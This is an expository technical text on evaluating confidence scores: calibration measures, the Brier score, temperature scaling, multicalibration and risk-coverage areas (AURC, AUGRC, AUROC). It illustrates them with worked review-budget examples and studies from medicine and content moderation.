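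Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showed that a useless confidence score can get a better ECE than a standard calibration method. They took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced all its confidences with a single number, its average accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 images. On 40,000 test images, ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts confidence with one fitted number, reduced it to 2.59%. The constant also scored 0.18% on ECE with equal-mass bins and on smooth ECE. Accuracy was unchanged, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have made the constant look best. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported little else.

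### The Brier score

Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration measure. A scoring rule is proper when a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. In the experiment with the constant confidence, the Brier score over all possible labels was 0.227 with no adjustment, 0.275 with the constant, and 0.220 with temperature scaling. By this measure, the constant was worse than no adjustment.

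The Brier score combines calibration with something closer to ranking. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, give the standard way of splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it is the same for every confidence score on the same answers. The split is exact when all outputs in a group have the same confidence.

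In the running example, C's tiers need probabilities, so suppose that each tier's probability is its share of correct answers, 0.70 in one and 0.986 in the other.

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Errors found in 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 10 |
| B | 0.0863 | 0.0278 | 0.0900 | 0.1485 | 60 |
| C | 0.0000 | 0.0171 | 0.0900 | 0.0729 | 30 |
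| D | 0.0100 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 | 0.0936 | 2 |

B has the worst Brier score and finds the most errors, six times as many as A. Its penalty comes from the reliability term, mostly because 900 answers have a confidence of 0.65 when they deserve 0.956. The penalty has no effect on the order in which people review the answers. (Whether recalibrating a score changes what reviewers catch is a separate question.)

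Resolution does better here, since it ranks B first. But it only measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the average, so it would be the same if the high and low labels were swapped. D has some resolution even though it sends reviewers to the wrong half of the answers. Resolution also summarises all the groups at once, so it can't show that C overtakes B when the team has time for 300 reviews.

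A model's reliability can improve while its resolution gets worse. Tang and Chen trained the same medical model in two ways, once to write its answer as text and once to give a probability for each possible answer. In 2,795 decisions about whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray, the version with probabilities had 126 times less reliability error (0.0010 compared with 0.1294), but its resolution was also lower (0.0102 compared with 0.0776). Part of that drop may only reflect fewer errors, because a model that makes fewer errors has less uncertainty to resolve, and resolution can't exceed uncertainty. Tang and Chen argue that the drop did no practical harm, since the error rate among the model's more confident decisions fell sharply. Still, reporting only the calibration result would have left out a change that matters to anyone using the score to sort cases.

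### Should every model report include calibration?

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that calibration should be a routine part of evaluating language models. They found no calibration results in the public reports they reviewed for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The report for the older GPT-4 did include a result, and described how training on human feedback had affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

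Their practical argument is strong because a calibration measure needs only a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was right, and most benchmarks with checkable answers can already supply both. They want every benchmark result and leaderboard to include a calibration score, and peer reviewers to treat a missing one as a gap in the method. They also point out that researchers use models' confidence to grade other models, generate training data and choose which examples to label, usually without checking whether that confidence is meaningful. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, so it doesn't test whether routine reporting would improve these practices.

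Their view of ranking measures is harder to accept for allocating review. They describe AUROC as "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" than calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. That is reasonable when a person or a software agent has to decide whether to act on a single answer, because there are no other answers to rank it against and the number itself has to be right. But a team with time for 100 reviews uses only the order to choose which answers to check. AUROC can mislead such a team too, as the comparison of B and C showed, but not because it ignores the numerical values.

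Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's example of a useful model also depends on ranking. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one that flags its errors to the one whose errors look the same as its correct answers. Score A is perfectly calibrated but flags nothing. They acknowledge that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, and note that the Brier score doesn't reward this in the same way.

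If leaderboards added only an ECE column, a developer could top it by giving every answer the same confidence score. Measuring error capture at one or two review budgets would immediately expose this, using the same confidence scores and correctness judgments as ECE.

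## Does better calibration help reviewers catch more errors?

When a team reviews a fixed number of answers, starting with the least confident, better calibration often doesn't change which errors it catches. A developer could recalibrate score B from the running example by replacing its two values, 0.55 and 0.65, with the share of correct answers at each, 0.40 and 0.956. The ECE would fall from 0.29 to 0, but reviewers would still check the same 100 answers first and find the same 60 errors.

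Any strictly increasing change to the confidence scores, meaning one that always gives the higher of two scores the higher new value, keeps the answers in the same order and preserves ties. People therefore review the same answers at every budget, and error capture, review precision, selective risk and error-detection AUROC all stay the same.

Some recalibration methods do change the order, for better or worse. Histogram binning groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. If one bin covers both of score B's values, 0.55 and 0.65, every answer gets 0.90, and score B becomes identical to score A. Recalibration improves score D, from the discussion of ECE. Its answers at 0.88 were right more often than those at 0.92, so replacing each value with its accuracy reverses their order.

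| Score | Confidence values | ECE, one bin per value | Errors found in 100 reviews |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| B | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.29 | 60 |
| B, each value recalibrated | 0.40 and 0.956 | 0 | 60 |
| B, both values in one bin | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0.88 and 0.92 | 0.10 | 2 |
| D, each value recalibrated | 0.98 and 0.82 | 0 | 18 |

If a score is perfectly calibrated, answers with lower confidence are wrong more often. Reviewers who check those answers first will therefore catch, on average, at least as many errors as they would by choosing answers at random, though Score A shows that they may not catch more.

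### Temperature scaling

The most common recalibration method is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, T, before this conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, which reduces overconfidence.

In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag content from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No labels changed, and the order of the confidence scores stayed the same because temperature scaling is a strictly increasing transformation when there are only two possible answers.

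*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a more extreme case. On medical exam questions, the fitted temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1.0 into about 0.50 to 0.62. Selective risk was unchanged at every level of coverage. Temperature scaling can also increase ECE. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label each pixel of an image, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043 for one method after temperature scaling, while the AUROC for ranking by uncertainty stayed at 0.722.

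With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change the order in which inputs are reviewed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with two inputs. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the model's confidence in its top answer is 0.576 for the first input and 0.512 for the second. At T = 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest confidence would now see the first input before the second.

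Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't prove that swaps are rare, since a pair can stay in its new order over a wide range of temperatures after crossing, but their experiments are better evidence for the claim.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

At each level of coverage, Rabanser and Papernot measure how far the accuracy of the released outputs falls below the accuracy under a perfect ordering. With 100 reviews in the running example, a perfect ordering would leave no errors and score B leaves 40, so the accuracy gap is 4.4 percentage points.

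They attribute this gap to five sources, and only one of them is the ranking. The right answer may be impossible to predict from the input, or the model may be too limited to learn it. A finite test sample adds random error. Incomplete training, or data that differ from the training data, can widen the gap further. The ranking error is what remains:

ranking error = average p among the outputs an ideal score would release − average p among the outputs actually released,

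where p is the true probability that an output is correct and both groups are the same size.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and the other 800 are certain to be right. The best possible confidence score would put those 200 first in line for review, and 100 reviews would find about 50 errors. About 50 more errors would go out unreviewed, leaving a gap of 5.6 points even though the ranking error is zero. A better confidence score could close that gap only by using more information about the answers.

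A strictly increasing recalibration does not change which outputs are released, so it does not change the ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling with many possible answers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The following results come from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. The gap is an average over all levels of coverage.

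| Network | ECE before | ECE after | Gap before | Gap after | Gap with five networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small CNN | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap by 16% to 24%. The five networks disagree more about some images than others, so averaging them adds information about which answers are doubtful. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a smaller test with the language model Gemma 3 4B. They also cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether calibration helps or harms selective classification.

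### Scores pooled across tasks

When one review queue combines scores from several tasks, calibration can greatly affect how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 75 of them incorrectly, and people can review 100 of the answers.

| Task | Answers | Wrong | Confidence | Confidence after calibration by task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | 100 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
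| Coding | 100 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Other | 800 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.975 |

Before calibration, all 100 reviews go to the coding answers, and reviewers find 5 of the 75 errors. After each task is calibrated separately, all 100 go to the legal answers, and reviewers find 50. The ECE before calibration is only 0.069, less than a quarter of score B's. A small calibration error can therefore do more damage than a large one, because the damage depends on whether the error puts answers in the wrong order.

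Recalibrating the pooled scores without using the task labels may fix only part of the problem. Isotonic regression, another standard method, finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. It can't put the legal answers below the coding answers, so it gives both groups their combined accuracy of 0.725. With those 200 answers tied, 100 reviews would find about 28 errors. Each task has its own score in this example, so a method that could reverse the order could find 22 more. In practice the scores would overlap, and if a legal answer and a coding answer both scored 0.85, only a method that used the task labels could distinguish them.

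The reliability of real models' confidence varies by task and language. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that language models have some ability to judge their own answers, but that this ability doesn't transfer reliably across tasks. It also cites a study that found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages very different from English.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Yao et al., 2026) found that a single confidence threshold accepts English requests more often than requests in other languages. Some of this difference may be justified, because English also kept more coverage when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same selective risk.

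*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that fitting one temperature to all the data can even make calibration worse for some groups. In the example, average confidence is 0.936 and accuracy is 0.925, so the system looks slightly overconfident. Lowering every score would fix the average but worsen the underconfidence of the coding answers.

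### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups, which can overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of grouping questions by topic. If medicine is one of the topics, the scores have to be right on average across medical questions.

This kind of calibration limits how many more errors a better ordering could catch. Suppose an ideal score would send some of the released answers to review and release an equal number of the reviewed ones. Those released answers had confidence at least as high as the reviewed ones. If confidence matched accuracy in both groups, the released answers would also be right at least as often, and the swap would catch no more errors. Any improvement must come from overconfidence in the released group or underconfidence in the reviewed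 group.

In the pooled example, the system released 100 legal answers that were overconfident by 0.40, while people reviewed 100 coding answers that were underconfident by 0.25. Over 100 answers each, these gaps total 40 + 25 = 65, so reviewing the legal answers instead of the coding answers can catch at most 65 more errors; it catches 45.

Rabanser and Papernot give a general version of this argument, in which multicalibration error bounds the ranking error. Their printed proof omits a division by coverage, so the correct bound is the multicalibration error divided by coverage. The correction hardly matters at 90% coverage, but at 10% it makes the bound ten times looser.

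The harder problem is that the bound only works if the groups used to measure multicalibration include the misplaced answers, and nobody knows in advance which answers those are. Calibrating by topic won't help if the confident errors are spread evenly across topics and share some other feature, such as a misleading phrase in the question.

Training a second model to predict the first one's errors can help find unknown groups in which the first model's confidence score is wrong. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves that beating a model's own estimate of its loss is equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration. If a second model with access to the inputs or internal activations predicts errors better than the confidence score does, it has found such groups.

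Rabanser and Papernot use this result to bound the multicalibration error by the square root of the second model's advantage in squared error. The bound can be very loose. For score A, a perfect error detector would have an advantage of 0.09, so the bound would be 0.30. That would allow for 300 more errors caught per 1,000 answers, when there are only 100 errors in total.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained small networks to predict an image classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew during training when the classifier used ordinary or temperature-scaled confidence, but hardly changed when it used the average of five networks. They write that this matches their theory "perfectly". But they plotted only the change since the first pass through the training data, so a flat line doesn't mean there was no advantage.

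### Intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has, using health records, chest X-rays or both. For each condition, they set aside the most uncertain predictions and used the rest to measure AUROC, which is how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. They repeated this at different cutoffs and summarised the results as the selective AUROC.

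One study tested three models that combined records and X-rays. In all three, the medical conditions with worse calibration on positive cases (patients who had the condition) tended to have lower selective AUROC. This suggests that better calibration would make review more effective, but the study's attempts to improve calibration gave mixed results.

| Training or adjustment | Overall ECE | Selective AUROC |
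|---|---:|---:|
| Main combined model | 2.08% | 0.705 |
| With temperature scaling | 1.97% | 0.705 |
| With loss upweighting | 4.88% | 0.764 |

Loss upweighting makes mistakes on patients with rare conditions count more during training. It improved calibration on positive cases and raised average selective AUROC, but more than doubled overall ECE. Lechuga López and colleagues report that the gains in selective performance varied between conditions and were "rarely statistically significant".

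Selective AUROC, which is computed on the patients not sent for review, can fall even as review catches more errors. For a rare condition, most patients have a low predicted probability, and the most uncertain predictions are often for the patients most likely to have it. Sending these patients to a doctor may catch many missed diagnoses, but it also leaves few positive cases among the remaining patients, and those few are hard to distinguish from the negatives. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which about 8% of patients had, AUROC was 0.856 on all patients and selective AUROC was 0.560. This drop doesn't show that review failed, because the study didn't count the errors among the predictions set aside.

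The measure of calibration on positive cases is also misleading. The paper defines it by the class the model predicts, but its formula groups patients by whether they had the condition, and the published numbers fit the formula. Gastrointestinal haemorrhage affected about 7% of patients, and the model using only health records had an overall ECE of 0.58% for it. Its error was 91.64% on positive cases and 6.89% on negative ones, which is consistent with an average predicted probability of about 8% for patients with bleeding and about 7% for those without it.

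A perfectly calibrated model that gave every patient a probability of 7% would have an error of 93% on positive cases. This measure therefore mostly reflects how rare a condition is and how hard it is for the model to detect. The study's correlation may only mean that selective AUROC is lower for conditions that are rare or hard to detect.

Hu's moderation results have the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, which it nearly always flagged, and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed 54% of harmful content, more than any of the other four.

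### Forecasting the catch

Calibrated scores let a team estimate how many errors it will catch before anyone checks an answer. If s is an answer's confidence, its chance of being wrong is 1 − s. Adding up 1 − s over the answers chosen for review gives the expected number of errors found, and adding it up over all answers gives the expected total. The forecast of error capture is therefore

forecast C(b) = Σ (1 − s) over reviewed answers / Σ (1 − s) over all answers.

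After recalibration, the forecast from score B is 100 × 0.60 = 60 errors among the reviewed answers and 900 × 0.044 ≈ 40 among the rest, both correct. With the original scores, the forecast is 45 errors among the reviewed answers and 315 among the rest. A manager using the original scores would expect the reviews to catch 45 of 360 errors (12.5%), but the same reviews would actually catch 60 of 100 (60%).

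The forecast is accurate if average confidence matches accuracy among both the reviewed and the released answers, even if calibration isn't perfect at every value. A low ECE on all answers doesn't guarantee this match. With 15 bins, score D has an ECE of 0, but its forecast for 100 reviews is 12 errors, while reviewers would find about 2.

When two scores are calibrated, a team can compare how many errors reviewers are expected to catch with each, without new labels. For 100 reviews, the forecast is 10 errors caught with score A and 60 with recalibrated B, so B is the better choice. This comparison is unreliable when calibration is uncertain, because a developer could raise a score's forecast just by lowering its lowest values.

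### Thresholds set in advance

Calibration also matters when a team can't wait for a whole batch and has to review every answer below a fixed confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the team would review all 1,000 answers using the original score B, but only 100 using the recalibrated version. Similarly, with the temperature of 47.9 in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, no confidence would be higher than about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.80 would send every answer to review.

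An operator can avoid this by adjusting the threshold whenever the scores change. With a threshold of 0.60, score B sends its 100 answers at 0.55 to review. If a model update adds 0.10 to every score, no answers will fall below 0.60, but raising the threshold to 0.70 restores the original queue. If nobody notices the change, those 100 answers will go unreviewed. A team that always reviews the 100 lowest-scoring answers would be unaffected.

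Reviewing a fixed number of answers has the opposite weakness, because the number doesn't rise when the answers get worse. Suppose that on a difficult day 300 answers have a calibrated confidence of 0.40 and 700 have 0.956, so about 211 are wrong. Reviewing the 100 answers with the lowest confidence catches about 60 of these errors. Reviewing every answer below a threshold of 0.60 catches about 180, if the team has time to review 300 answers instead of 100. A manager can therefore use the number of answers below a well-calibrated threshold to see when the team needs more reviewers, which a fixed count would not show.

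Even when conditions stay the same, choosing a threshold on a small sample makes the review workload hard to predict. Rabanser and Papernot put the typical error in coverage at about √(c(1 − c)/m), where c is the intended coverage and m is the number of outputs used to choose the threshold. At 90% coverage with m = 100, the typical error is 3 percentage points, so a team expecting 100 reviews per 1,000 answers might easily get 70 or 130. With m = 1,000, it falls to about 1 point.

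Calibration can't add possible thresholds when many answers have the same confidence score. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compared ways of getting confidence scores from language models in 25 settings. Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, while a calibrated score built from several sub-tasks took up to 282.

### Comparing harm with the cost of review

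Chow's cost-based rule uses the confidence values as well as their order, so it needs calibrated scores. When reviewers correct every error they see, the rule is to review an item whenever (1 − s)L > c, where s is the confidence, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a review.

If an error costs $10 and a review costs $1, the rule selects every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

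| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Original score B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Recalibrated score B | 100 | 40 | 500 |

Using the original scores is no better than reviewing nothing, because the rule treats the 900 answers scored 0.65 as if 35% were wrong. Only 4.4% are, so checking them costs more than it saves. Recalibration halves the total cost without changing the order of the answers.

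Calibrated scores can also help decide how many reviewers to hire. Reviewing the next answer is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is greater than c/L, which is 10% here. With score B, the team should therefore stop after 100 reviews. If L differs between answers, calibration can also change the order of review, because the team should then rank answers by (1 − s)L instead of by s.

### Calibrating the answers that go out

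A team may also want calibrated confidence because people will use the numbers attached to the released answers. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. A prediction that the patient won't develop cancer is probably right, but a doctor who knows about the 30% risk might treat the patient very differently.

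They therefore train a selector to hold back outputs with unreliable confidence, so that the remaining confidence scores are as well calibrated as possible. Across several image classification and lung cancer tasks, this reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with typical methods such as selecting by confidence, with error summarised over all levels of coverage. Zollo and colleagues go further by training the selector and the recalibration method together.

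Keeping a system's released outputs calibrated can conflict with catching errors. Zollo and colleagues describe a system with two groups of predictions, both with a confidence of 0.70. One group is right 70% of the time and the other 99%. To keep its released outputs calibrated, the system would release the first group and hold back the second, which is badly underconfident. If people then reviewed what the system held back, they would find about one error per 100 reviews, compared with about 30 if they reviewed the released group.

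## What do risk-coverage curves and the areas under them measure?

A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk, the error rate among released answers, at every level of coverage. To draw one, an evaluator takes a sample of answers marked right or wrong, releases them one at a time from most to least confident, and records the coverage and selective risk after each release. If there are five answers and the third and fifth most confident are wrong, coverage rises by 20 percentage points with each release, and selective risk is 0 after the first two releases, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

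| Answers released | Latest answer | Errors released | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Generalised risk divides the number of released errors by the total number of answers, here five, so it never falls as coverage grows. Selective risk divides by the number of answers released so far, so it falls whenever a right answer is released after an error, as at the fourth release.

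AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.197 here. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk curve, is the average of the generalised risks, which is 0.160. Lower is better for both. If E_k is the number of errors among the k most confident answers,

AURC = (1 / N) × Σ E_k / k

AUGRC = (1 / N) × Σ E_k / N,

where k runs from 1 to N.

If the most confident answer is wrong instead of the third, AURC rises from 0.197 to 0.497 and AUGRC from 0.160 to 0.240. But a team with time for two reviews would catch one of the two errors in both cases, because it would check only the two least confident answers.

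In the running example, the selective risk for score B is 4.4% at every coverage up to 90%, because the 900 answers marked 0.65 go out in random order. It then climbs to 10% as the last 100 answers go out. For score C, the risk is 1.4% up to 70% coverage and then climbs to 10%.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives a formula for AURC that assumes no ties. A straight line across a tied group is correct for generalised risk but usually wrong for selective risk and for the accuracy plots mentioned earlier. If an evaluator calculates selective risk only at the edges of the tied groups and joins those points with straight lines starting from zero, the AURC will be 0.05 instead of 0.10 for score A, and 0.027 instead of 0.047 for score B. The same method gives the correct AUGRC.

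### Comparing the scores by area

The table below also includes excess AURC, which is a score's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering.

| Score | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC | Errors found in 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 10 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 60 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 30 |
| Perfect order | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 100 |

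C's lead over B on AUROC carries over to all three areas, even though B is the better choice for 100 reviews.

Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because the wrong answers are still included as coverage approaches 100%. With an error rate of e, the lowest possible AURC is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), or about 0.005 in the example. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed excess AURC in 2018 to measure the quality of the ranking without the effect of the model's accuracy.

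Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that excess AURC still partly depends on the model's error rate, e. For example, a random confidence score has an AURC of e, so its excess AURC is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). That is 0.049 when 5% of answers are wrong and 0.25 when 30% are, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

AUGRC has a simpler relationship to ranking quality. Traub and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, derived

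AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2.

The last term is the AUGRC of a perfect ordering. Subtracting it leaves a fixed multiple of 1 − AUROC, so when two scores rank the same model's answers, the one with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, points out that AUGRC therefore can't serve as an independent check on an AUROC comparison.

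Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. That probability is twice the AUGRC. For score C, it is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, while the AUGRC is 0.02. The missing factor of two doesn't affect comparisons between scores, but it matters to anyone reading an AUGRC as a probability. It is more useful to read AUGRC as the share of all outputs that are wrong and go out unreviewed, averaged over every possible review budget.

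### How much each error counts

These measures differ in how they weight an error by its position in the confidence ordering. An error's confidence percentile, G, is the share of outputs with lower confidence. The error goes out unreviewed at every review budget below G.

AUGRC counts an error equally at every review budget b from 0 to G, so the error's weight is G. AURC also divides by coverage, 1 − b, so an error counts for more when fewer answers are left unreviewed. Integrating 1/(1 − b) from b = 0 to G gives a weight of −ln(1 − G), which Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. At a single fixed budget b, an error counts as missed only if G is greater than b.

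| Confidence percentile G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC | Missed with 200 reviews of 1,000? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.10 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | yes |

AURC and AUGRC give nearly the same weight to an error at a low confidence percentile. As the percentile approaches the top, the error's weight in AURC grows without limit. The most confident tenth of outputs accounts for 33% of the total weight in AURC and 19% in AUGRC.

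If a team reviews the 200 least confident of 1,000 answers, errors at the 50th and 99th percentiles of confidence are equally bad, since both go out unreviewed. AURC gives the error at the 99th percentile almost seven times as much weight, and AUGRC gives it twice as much. Errors at the 19th and 21st percentiles have almost the same weight in either area, but the team would review only the first.

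The AURC weighting makes more sense if an operator might release only a few of the most confident answers. If the operator releases 10 answers and one is wrong, the selective risk is 10%, which is the error rate users face. A team that always releases 80% or 90% of its answers has less reason to use this weighting, because it never operates at such low coverage.

### Capture averaged over every budget

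AUROC is also directly related to the share of errors that review catches. Review catches an error at percentile G at every budget above G, which is a share 1 − G of all budgets. The share of errors caught, averaged over all budgets, is therefore the average of 1 − G over the errors.

For any one error, 1 − G is the share of outputs with higher confidence. A share 1 − e of the outputs are correct, and on average a fraction AUROC of these have higher confidence than the error. The remaining share, e, are wrong, and on average half of these have higher confidence, because in any pair of errors one ranks above the other. Adding the two parts gives

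average capture = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC.

For score B this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.75, and for score C it is 0.80. Since generalised risk is e × (1 − C(b)), AUGRC is e times the average share of errors missed:

AUGRC = e × (1 − average capture).

That gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for B and 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 for C, as in the table.

Gulati and Wunder proved the formula for average capture in a different way, by following the ROC curve as the budget grows. In a finite sample, averaging over budgets of 1 to N reviews adds a term of 1/(2N). They checked the result on twelve sets of real confidence scores, and the two sides of the formula matched once they included that term.

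The identity explains how C can have the better AUROC and still be the worse choice. The capture curves cross at a budget of about 22%. B's lead below that point adds 3.3 percentage points to its average capture, while C's lead above it adds 8.3 points to C's. C's average is therefore 5 points higher, but its advantage comes entirely from budgets that a team with 100 reviews will never have.

Gulati and Wunder observe that AUROC gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, and they raise the same objection to AURC. Franc and colleagues describe AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random, but few review teams set their workload that way.

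Similar disagreements occur with real scores. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared two confidence scores from the same predictor, its raw score and a margin. In one test, the margin did better over the whole curve, but the raw score was 8.2 percentage points better at the 10% operating point. The paper calls that gap unresolved either way, so it bases its claim on AUROC and names no winner at that operating point.

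A low area under a curve doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe at every coverage, because the area is an average over coverages. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the area under a curve of missed critical cases, and describes a policy with a low area as "consistently safe regardless of the chosen coverage threshold". But the paper also explains that a policy can do well at coverages of 50% to 70%, do worse than a rival at 80%, and still have the lower area, and it reports that this happened in one of its experiments.

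### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because it can get worse when a model becomes more accurate and ranks its errors better. In the five-answer example, AURC is 0.50 if the first and fifth most confident answers are wrong, but 0.35 if the second and fourth are wrong instead. AUROC and AUGRC are the same in both cases, and reviewing the two least confident answers would catch one error in each. Moving a few errors down from the top of the confidence ranking can therefore improve AURC even if accuracy or AUROC falls slightly. Traub and colleagues construct such a case with 20 predictions.

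AUGRC does not have this problem. It always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

To see whether the difference matters in practice, they compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. On five of the six, the three best scores changed when they used AUGRC instead of AURC. The rankings under both measures were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance variation in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes.

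On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for example, MCD-PE had a better AURC than DG-Res, even though the network with DG-Res was more accurate and ranked its errors better. DG-Res is a score from a network trained with an option to abstain, while MCD-PE runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures the uncertainty of the combined prediction. In the full benchmark, DG-Res ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while MCD-PE ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

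A few confident errors caused the reversal. Only four of DG-Res's 446 errors were among the 27% or so of images it was most confident about, but each produced a sharp peak in selective risk. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or mislabeled images among the most confident errors of both methods. AURC had therefore given the most weight to the cases where the labels were least reliable.

The running example illustrates how much bad labels can matter. Suppose a perfect ordering puts all 100 errors first, and then someone mislabels five of the 900 correct answers as wrong. If the five are spread evenly through the ordering, AURC roughly doubles, from 0.005 to 0.011, while AUGRC rises from 0.005 to 0.008. Measured error capture with 100 reviews falls only from 100% to 95%.

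The benchmark is good evidence that the choice of area affects which methods look best. It doesn't test whether AUGRC better predicts how many errors a particular budget will catch, and B and C show that AUGRC can also fail at this.

### The case for AURC

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) recommended AURC for a different reason: AUROC can rise when a model makes more mistakes. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and made worse versions of it by turning its least confident correct predictions into errors, leaving all other predictions and every confidence score unchanged.

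| Correct predictions turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605 |

Every change made the classifier worse, but AUROC kept rising. The added errors had low confidence, so they were easy to catch and improved the average ranking of errors. AURC also rose, which correctly reflected the decline because a higher AURC means worse performance.

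This is a strong argument against using AUROC to compare models with different accuracy. It doesn't favour AURC over AUGRC, which didn't exist at the time. Turning a correct answer into an error always increases AUGRC too, because the new error adds its own percentile and the percentiles of the other errors don't change.

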